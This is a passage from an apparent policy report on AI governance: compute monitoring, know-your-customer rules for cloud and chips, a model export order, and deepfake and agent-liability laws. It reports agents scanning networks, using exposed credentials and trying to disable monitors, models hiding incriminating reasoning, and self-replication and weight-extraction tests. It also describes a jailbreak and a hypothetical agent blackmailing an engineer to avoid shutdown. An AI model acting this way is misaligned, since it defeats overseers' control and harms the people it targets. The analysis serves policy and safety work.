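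Internal monitoring also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic's misuse filter adds about 1%. The companies, models and workloads differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer that already runs a misuse filter would still have to add most of the computing power that monitoring needs.

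An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening.

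Better tests would help settle how far the overlap extends. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an October 2026 OpenAI publication about tests of monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to disable the monitors. Results like these are more directly relevant to loss of control than how often a chatbot refuses bad requests.

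### What a filtering duty would have to say

To reach a developer's own experiments, a statute would need to contain roughly the following:

1. The duty covers models that a developer runs for itself in training, testing and research, including models it never plans to release.
2. The developer monitors what a system does as well as what it writes, and checks those actions against what the system had permission to do.
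3. A developer may switch off blocking for a capability test, but it must keep monitoring and must contain the test by other means.
4. Alerts go, within a fixed time, to people with the authority to stop the run.

The third provision matters most in practice. Without it, lawmakers would have to either ban honest capability tests or exempt them entirely, and an exemption would have covered the July evaluations.

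Developers can do all of this. Since August 2026, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. It aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI made a similar change after agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it now monitors evaluations in real time and has tightened their internet access. But OpenAI adopted its rules voluntarily and can relax them.

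Existing law requires less. The European Union's coming ban on systems for making intimate deepfakes gives providers of image generators a strong reason to filter requests, but only for that kind of content. The minimum standard for safeguards proposed by FAR.AI, a research organisation, is broader, but it is not law and grew out of tests of how well models resist outside attackers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not require a filter or a monitor, so a developer could comply while running neither on its training runs. Neither SB 53 nor the European ban contains the four provisions above, though a pending bill somewhere may go further.

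## Customer identity checks and limits on access

Companies use identity checks to decide who may send requests to a model or rent the computers that run one, whereas they use output filters to judge each request. The term know-your-customer (KYC) comes from banks, which have long checked their customers to keep out money launderers. Identity checks were designed to stop human wrongdoers, but they have also hindered AI models in tests of whether a model could spread by itself.

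### What a seller has to do

A full KYC rule has five steps. At a cloud company, which rents out computing power, they might go like this:

1. *Collect.* The company asks for a name, an address and a means of payment. It asks a business customer who owns it.
2. *Verify.* It compares the answers with something that is hard to invent, such as a passport and a live photograph, or an entry in a company register.
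3. *Screen.* It looks for the customer and its owners on government lists of sanctioned people and restricted companies.
4. *Watch.* Once the account is open, staff look for warning signs, such as a two-person firm that suddenly rents hundreds of chips.
5. *Refuse or report.* The company turns the customer away, closes the account or tells the authorities.

Verification confirms that a passport belongs to the applicant but doesn't reveal what the applicant plans to do. Screening finds only people whom a government has already listed. A first-time offender with a real passport would pass both checks and could be caught only at the fourth step, when the seller looks at the customer's conduct.

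The same steps work for access to powerful models and for synthetic DNA, though the evidence differs. A model developer can monitor what a customer asks for. A DNA manufacturer can compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask anyone ordering a dangerous one for proof of a legitimate laboratory. The sequence comparison works equally well if an AI system placed the order under a stolen name, so it is one of the better measures for addressing both misuse and loss of control, although it covers only one route to harm.

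### The law on rented computers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. It would have required the companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on executive orders from 2021 and 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

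Later rules use export controls on chips to address rented computing. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient has "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had also been renting them in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on data centres abroad.

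Under the central test, as described in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a listed country. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), and exempts commercial systems that recommend products or content.

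A chip supplier must find out whether the data centre it supplies checks its customers and who ultimately owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so they have until mid-February 2027.

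It is less clear whether BIS has the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. BIS also lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the authority. Congress may settle the matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and that one candidate text would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

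Even if the November rule survives, it is a poor substitute for the 2024 proposal as a defence against an escaped model. Its threshold of 750 chips is equivalent to about 94 servers, since servers commonly hold eight of these chips. A model renting one or two servers would fall far below that threshold, and it would have no parent company in a listed country.

### DNA and access to models

American rules on synthetic DNA have mostly applied to federally funded research. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from manufacturers that screen both orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The administration's AI Action Plan called for customer verification and a way to enforce it that July, but the 90-day deadline passed without a replacement. Many large manufacturers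 screen voluntarily, but a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't.

Model developers have largely written their own rules on identity checks and access. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface (API). The US government came closest to imposing its own check in June 2026, when it restricted access by nationality.

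### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

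Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

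The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. On 30 June it identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

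These explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak would make the model more useful to a foreign intelligence service, but they come from different parties. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, so Anthropic is the main first-hand source on the Amazon report. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing the report down. It says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

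Anthropic shut off both models for everyone on the day of the letter because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card reveal little about citizenship, and checking who used the models through business customers was harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee may use one without logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers and their staff to comply without cutting off everyone.

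Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

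Anthropic had made one technical change, the additional classifier that blocks the reported technique at the price of more false alarms. It also made several promises:

- Government testers would get early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic would notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint security research.
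- It would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

According to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and report malicious activity (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, The Straits Times).

The government first restricted who could use the models, then settled for commitments to a better filter, earlier testing and more reporting, none of which is a nationality check. Earlier testing, at least, could help against both misuse and loss of control if testers look for misaligned behaviour as well as dangerous skills users might exploit. But the commitments are voluntary and worded mostly around cybersecurity and jailbreaks.

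The legal precedent may matter more than the 18 days. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce took two new steps by treating an AI model as an item under export control and treating remote access to that model as an export. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had supported the view that remote access was not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026).

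OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request but without a formal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

Unlike ordinary KYC, the June order applied within the developer, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. That makes it relevant to loss of control, but it distinguished between employees by nationality. An American engineer could have started the same internal test of Mythos 5 on 13 June as on 11 June, with the same permissions and the same chance of something going wrong.

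### A criminal and a reseller

An identity check's value depends heavily on who or what is asking for service. Suppose a cloud company follows all five steps.

The first applicant is a criminal who wants to run an AI model for fraud. The company refuses him if he is on a sanctions list or uses an obviously forged ID. If he has a clean record, the company gives him an account but now has his verified name, which may deter him and gives the police a lead if he goes ahead.

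If he rents from a reseller instead, the cloud company can check the reseller, find a genuine business and approve it without learning who is using the machines. The 2024 proposal would have extended the checks to foreign resellers for this reason, and the November rule covers access through intermediaries. One example is Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, which has faced allegations that it helped to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce added it to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026.

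Resellers also matter for loss of control, because any seller that skips identity checks will skip them whether the customer is a fraudster or an AI system.

### A model that has escaped

If an escaped model tried to rent computers, the cloud company would ask it for a name, an identity document and perhaps a live photograph. The company asks every applicant for the same things, so it doesn't matter whether a criminal sent the model or it left on its own. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can therefore work when no human wrongdoer is involved, and they don't need the model's cooperation.

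Experimental evidence supports this. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying them onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could set up machines at cloud providers and extract weights where security was simple, but they struggled to pass KYC checks or build copies that would last. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted.

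Those scores are less impressive than they sound, and more worrying. The measure, pass@10, is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts reaches 50% when p, the chance of success on each attempt, is only about 6.7%. A model with that score may fail a task more than nine times in ten. But ten attempts are a realistic allowance for an identity check, since an escaped model could apply to many companies. A check that stops 93% of attempts would let at least one of ten through about half the time, and one that stops 99% would let at least one through about 10% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because a fake document that fails at one company may well fail at the next. This would lower the model's chances,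 and companies could lower them further by warning each other about rejected applicants.

RepliBench tested systems from early 2025 and is now out of date as a guide to what models can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that success on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The models' weak point had also moved, which matters more for KYC. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the tasks at which models had improved.

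This is consistent with the February 2026 judgement by Bengio and colleagues that models could not reliably pass such checks, since models can get much better at a task and still be unreliable at it. AISI ran its tests in simplified settings and found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. It also thought they were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's list of publications showed no newer RepliBench results by late November 2026, so nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence how the latest models would do against a cloud company's checks.

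A model may be able to avoid customer identity checks by breaking into computers instead of renting them. In a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, a US research group, AI agents broke into other computers, copied model weights onto them and started working replicas, which went on to attack further machines. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The test machines were easy targets, however. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought the results might look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

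The evidence supports only a limited role for KYC in protecting against loss of control. Identity checks close off the easiest legal way to get computers and push a model towards routes that require more skill or leave more traces. This protection shrinks as models get better at passing the checks or avoiding them.

### Why stolen accounts weaken the barrier

Using the account of someone who has already passed an identity check is easier than forging a passport to pass one. A seller normally verifies a customer once, when the account opens. After that, it recognises the customer by a password or an access key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the account as if they were the customer, and the seller's records will show a verified business renting a few more machines.

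Access keys are easy for software to use because programs have to send them without a person present. Developers therefore store them in files and scripts, where an agent working on a company's code may find them. The July 2026 agents had no trouble using exposed Hugging Face credentials once they had found some. Stricter checks on new customers don't prevent this, and may make existing accounts more attractive to steal.

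The remedy has to come from the fourth step. A company can detect when an account starts renting machines in a new region or at ten times its usual rate, and require a person to confirm before supplying more. It can also make keys expire quickly and limit what each one can buy. These limits on access and permissions work against both thieves and AI systems. They also delay honest customers whose needs suddenly grow, which is a reason to reserve human confirmation for large or unusual orders.

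An escaped model might also recruit a person. RepliBench's published summary says that models could soon be able to replicate autonomously if they improve where they were weak or get human help. Someone willing to show a real passport for a fee would defeat most checks at the point of sale. But the company would still have a name to give the authorities, and investigators could find out which machines that person rented.

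### A developer running its own model

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules do not apply when a developer trains a model in its own data centre and lets it work on internal research, because nobody opens an account and no seller has a reason to ask for identification. They still do not apply if the model starts to disable its monitoring or widen its permissions.

Renting the computers from a cloud company doesn't change this much. The company would check the customer's identity, correctly find that it is a well-known AI developer, and approve the order. Close monitoring might reveal an unusual pattern of use, but large training runs are normal for such a customer, and the cloud company doesn't know which actions the developer has authorised. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would at least have learned that some large training runs were under way, but only those for foreign customers, and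 nobody would have had to check what the models did.

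## Penalties for harmful uses and deepfake crimes

Penalties leave access to an AI system open and try to deter misuse, whereas identity checks keep some people from getting access. Deterrence only works on someone who weighs the consequences, so penalties depend on a human wrongdoer more than any other misuse remedy does.

### When a penalty deters

Economists usually describe deterrence with a simple inequality. A penalty deters an offence when

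p × S > G

Here p is the chance of punishment, S is the severity of the punishment expressed in money, and G is what the offender expects to gain.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $50,000 and carries a 5% risk of a $500,000 penalty. The expected cost is 0.05 × $500,000, or $25,000, which is half the gain, so the fraud is still profitable. If Congress doubles the penalty to $1 million, the expected cost rises to $50,000 and the fraudster would only break even.

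Doubling the chance of punishment to 10% would have the same effect in the formula. In practice, criminologists have mostly found that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence, which many offenders don't know. But a legislature can raise a maximum sentence with one vote, while catching more fraudsters takes investigators and money.

Now suppose an AI agent takes the $50,000 on its own initiative to buy computing power without authorisation. No person weighed the gain against the expected penalty. The agent would do the same thing whether Congress set the penalty at $1 million or $1 billion, because no court can fine or imprison it.

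Criminal law might still have an indirect effect, because developers train models to refuse illegal requests and may add new crimes to that training. But the size of the penalty doesn't change this effect, and the effect is unreliable when training has gone wrong, as it has in a misaligned model.

### Fraud with a cloned voice

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) provides real numbers for the inequality. A Florida man used AI to mimic a popular online streamer's voice and, posing as him, defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency.

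If he kept all the money and faced a 5% risk of punishment, the penalty would have deterred him only if avoiding it was worth more than $5.2 million to him. Over a 47-month sentence, that is about $1.3 million for each year of freedom. At a 50% risk, it is about $133,000 a year, which many people would consider a fair price for staying out of prison. The same sentence can therefore deter strongly or weakly, depending on how often investigators catch people like him.

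The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a House bill from November 2025, would raise the maximum fines for several kinds of fraud when the offender used AI. A convincing imitation of a trusted voice may help an offender take more money or avoid detection, so there is a reasonable argument for a heavier penalty to offset that advantage. But a higher maximum would probably change few sentences, because judges already have plenty of room below the existing one. Federal law allows up to 20 years for ordinary wire fraud, about five times what the Florida man received.

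### The Take It Down Act

Sexual deepfakes needed new laws more than fraud did, because a fake picture may involve no theft, and older laws against sharing intimate images often assumed the image was real. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created a new crime and imposed a duty on platforms.

The crime is knowingly publishing a "digital forgery" online. This means an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. When the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

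- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended to cause harm by publishing it, or did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years. For images of children it is three, and prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery to frighten or extort someone carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a child. Courts must also order offenders to pay restitution. The act does not make it a crime to create a forgery and keep it, or to supply the software for making one.

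The duty on platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. It works like this:

1. The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that they did not consent to its publication.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
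4. If it fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to IBTimes UK (2026).

The third step is weaker than it may appear, since an altered copy is not identical and may require another request.

The deterrence inequality also explains the main objection to the duty. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from legal claims over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but it risks the penalty if it keeps the image. If the FTC pursued every violation, keeping an image when the request had a 1% chance of being valid would have an expected cost of about $531, while removing it would cost almost nothing. The FTC can't pursue every case, so the true figure is lower, but the incentive still favours removal. Cole (2026) notes in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind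 Bars* that free-speech advocates worry people will use the 48-hour rule to censor lawful material.

### Grok and the DEFIANCE Act

Four months before that duty began, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was posting sexualised images of real people on the social network X at users' request. Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026) connects the outcry over images of women and children with a bill to let victims sue, which the Senate passed unanimously on 13 January 2026.

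The scandal probably explains the bill's timing better than its contents, because the Senate had already passed a version of it in 2024. The House never voted on that version.

Under the U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed an intimate forgery, made or possessed one with intent to disclose it, or solicited and received one. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew about or recklessly ignored the lack of consent. Making a forgery would be enough by itself if the maker also knew, or recklessly ignored, that it had harmed the victim or was likely to. The bill would therefore apply earlier than the Take It Down Act, before anyone posts the picture.

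Victims could recover $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. A label saying that the image is fake would be no defence. Other legislatures have required content labels, but the bill's findings state that labels do not reduce the harm to the people depicted.

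Representative Laurel Lee, a Republican sponsor, said the bill is "not a cause of action against a tech company". Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to the 2024 version because she thought platforms trying to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The bill allows suits against "any person", a term that in federal law normally includes companies, and it contains no exemption for AI developers. But to win against the company behind an image generator, a victim would have to prove that it knowingly made or disclosed the forgery, which is difficult when software produces images automatically for millions of users. Lee therefore seems right in most cases, though a company that kept generating such images after specific warnings would be more likely to be held liable.

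The bill has not become law. It was still waiting in the House on 2 December 2026, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), and it will lapse if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January. It has stalled even though it has 70 House co-sponsors, half from each party, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*, which also reports that in June OpenAI became the first AI company to back it. CBS News asked Speaker Mike Johnson's office in November why the bill had stalled but got no answer, according to its report *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

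### States, other countries and bans on tools

At least 45 American states have their own laws on intimate deepfakes, according to TechSpot's *Ohio man pleads guilty in first case under federal law*. Most target people who make or share the images. Other countries' laws apply at different stages. Australia punishes people who share sexual deepfakes, with a longer maximum sentence for those who also made them. Since 2024, South Korea has punished people for merely possessing or watching them. Britain passed a law in 2025 against creating one or asking someone else to, but the offence did not take effect until early 2026, after the outcry over Grok.

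Minnesota has gone further by banning "nudification" technology, software that makes clothed people in photographs appear naked. The European Union has similarly banned AI systems for making intimate deepfakes. These bans apply to suppliers, so they can prevent such images from being made.

A ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people is difficult to draft. It can easily cover an app sold for that purpose, but Grok is a general chatbot that can also edit ordinary photographs. If the ban covers only purpose-built apps, users can turn to general ones. If it covers any system that can make such images, it requires every image developer to install effective filters, and perhaps punishes those whose filters occasionally fail. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudification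 apps or for Grok's pictures of people in bathing suits, but he thinks the law is much too broad and that xAI has a good First Amendment case.

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act suggests that banning a single app would do little. Investigators found evidence of more than two dozen AI platforms and over 100 models on the offender's devices, so he could have continued even after losing access to several of them.

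### What each kind of deepfake law would do about a misaligned system

Deepfake laws combine three devices, and the four questions give different answers for each.

| | Punishing the person | Making platforms remove images | Banning tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Publishers and people who threaten to publish; in some laws, makers and viewers | Platforms that host users' content | Suppliers of the tool |
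| When does it start to apply? | Usually at publication, sometimes at creation | When a victim sends a valid request | Usually when the supplier offers the tool |
| What does it observe? | The image and the person's state of mind | The image and the request | Whether the tool makes forbidden images |
| Does it need a human wrongdoer or the system's cooperation? | A human wrongdoer | Neither | Neither, if the supplier has removed the ability |

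If an AI agent threatened to publish a fake intimate picture of an engineer to stop her from shutting it down, it would not be committing a federal crime, although a human who made the same threat would be. The offence requires a "person" who intentionally makes the threat, and prosecutors might find no human who intended it.

If the agent posts the picture, the engineer can still have it removed, because her request has to identify the image but not who published it. The removal duty was written for human abusers, but it already covers this case. Its overlap with loss of control is very small, since removal would reduce the harm done to the engineer but leave the agent running.

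A ban on tools comes closer to a safety rule for developers, because it makes them responsible for what a system can do before anyone uses it. Whatever its aims, an agent could not make the picture of the engineer with a tool that lacked the ability. But a ban on nudification removes only one method of blackmail. It leaves the agent's permissions, credentials and access to servers unchanged, so a developer could comply fully and still lose control of its model.

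Extending the same approach to loss of control would take more than rewording the law. A regulator can test an image generator by asking it for forbidden pictures. But the abilities that matter for loss of control, such as writing code, managing servers and finding software vulnerabilities, are also what customers pay for. Banning them would ban much of the product, so a law would instead have to govern how developers contain and supervise them.

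### What deepfake laws do for victims

Legislators wrote these laws to protect people from sexual abuse with fake images. They never meant the laws to address loss of control, so it would be unfair to judge the laws only on that.

The need for penalties is clear. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide by a law firm that represents victims, says that nudification apps had reached 483 million downloads by April 2026 and had earned over $122 million. That is about 25 cents a download, so this kind of abuse costs almost nothing. The guide also cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 2025. These figures are second-hand, and downloads don't count users or victims, but the figures would have to be wildly wrong for the problem to be minor.

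The first criminal case under the Take It Down Act shows why prosecutors wanted the offence. James Strahler, from Ohio, used AI to make sexual images of women he was harassing and of children from his community, and Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes. In September 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Most of that term is presumably for his other crimes, since the maximum for publishing a forgery is two or three years and he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

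The case is poor evidence that punishment deters. Police charged Strahler with misdemeanours early in 2025, and Cole reports that he went on harassing his victims after his release. He knew that the police had identified him, so his chance of punishment was high. The prison sentence still protects his victims by keeping him away from them, so punishment can be worthwhile even when the threat of it does not deter.

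Other enforcement has been modest so far. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to report platforms that miss the deadline. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). These reports cover official actions but not how many images platforms removed after a request, which would be a better measure of whether the duty works.

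There are very few prosecutions compared with the amount of abuse. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of online child abuse, received over 1.5 million tips related to AI-generated content in 2025, according to TechSpot. The number of tips is not a count of offenders, but with so many reports, most offenders can reasonably expect to escape punishment, and raising the maximum sentence would do little to change that.

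The removal duty avoids this weakness because a victim can use it without knowing who made the picture. Victims often can't find out, as Congress acknowledges in the DEFIANCE Act's findings. A right to sue helps those who do know, and it doesn't depend on a prosecutor taking up the case. For many victims, removal is likely to be the most useful measure, even though the criminal penalties get more attention.

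The Constitution still limits these laws. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse imagery at home if it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such material. The Take It Down Act avoids some of this difficulty because it covers only publishing, or threatening to publish, images of identifiable people.

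### When nobody intended the crime

A crime normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, and American law recognises several such states. Someone acts purposely if they want the result, knowingly if they are practically certain of it, recklessly if they ignore a serious risk they are aware of, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The Take It Down Act requires knowing publication, so a person who posts a forgery by accident has not committed the offence.

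This requirement protects people from prison for honest mistakes. It also leaves a gap when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes some reckless damage, but only when it results from someone intentionally accessing a computer without permission. If the agent broke in on its own initiative, its operator may not have intended any access.

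Prosecutors can't fill the gap by treating the agent's conduct as proof of its developer's intent. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional discussion in October warned against that inference and thought civil law was more promising. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, but not intent to cause harm. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the audience that lawyers would go after the company rather than the model.

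### Making companies answer for agents that hack

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would close much of the gap for hacking. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes it, the bill has three main parts:

- *Operators* would be liable under the hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
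- *Developers* would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- *The federal and state attorneys general* could sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

The bill bases fault on a company's earlier decision to build or run an agent without dealing properly with a danger it should have recognised. This applies even if nobody wanted the agent to hack a hospital.

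Under the "had reason to know" wording, a developer cannot plead ignorance if a reasonable company would have tested its models for hacking ability. If the law required actual knowledge, a developer could protect itself by not running those tests. The leading developers could hardly plead ignorance anyway, since they publish the results of such tests.

That standard is also open to objection because "had reason to know" is the language of negligence, an unusual basis for sending someone to prison. Hawley described a stricter standard in a newspaper article before the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wrote that companies should be liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", which suggests that they must have ignored a known risk. Recklessness seems the better test for prison sentences, with negligence reserved for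 damages.

The bill also makes the size of a penalty matter again, because a company can weigh it in advance. Suppose monitoring its agents would cost a developer $2 million a year and cut the annual chance of a serious hacking incident from 10% to 4%. The developer saves money by monitoring if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × S

Here c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an incident without it and with it, q is the chance that the company has to pay after an incident, and S is the amount it pays.

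With a $50 million penalty that is certain to be collected, monitoring saves the company 0.06 × $50 million, or $3 million, so it is worth buying. If victims or prosecutors succeed only half the time, the saving falls to $1.5 million and monitoring is no longer worth buying. Doubling the penalty brings the saving back to $3 million. A larger penalty made no difference to the agent that took $50,000, but here it affects whether the company monitors the agent.

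These bills therefore no longer target only misuse. They can apply without a malicious user or a recognisably harmful picture or text. They impose liability, one of the broad mechanisms, although the Hawley-Murphy bill limits it to hacking.

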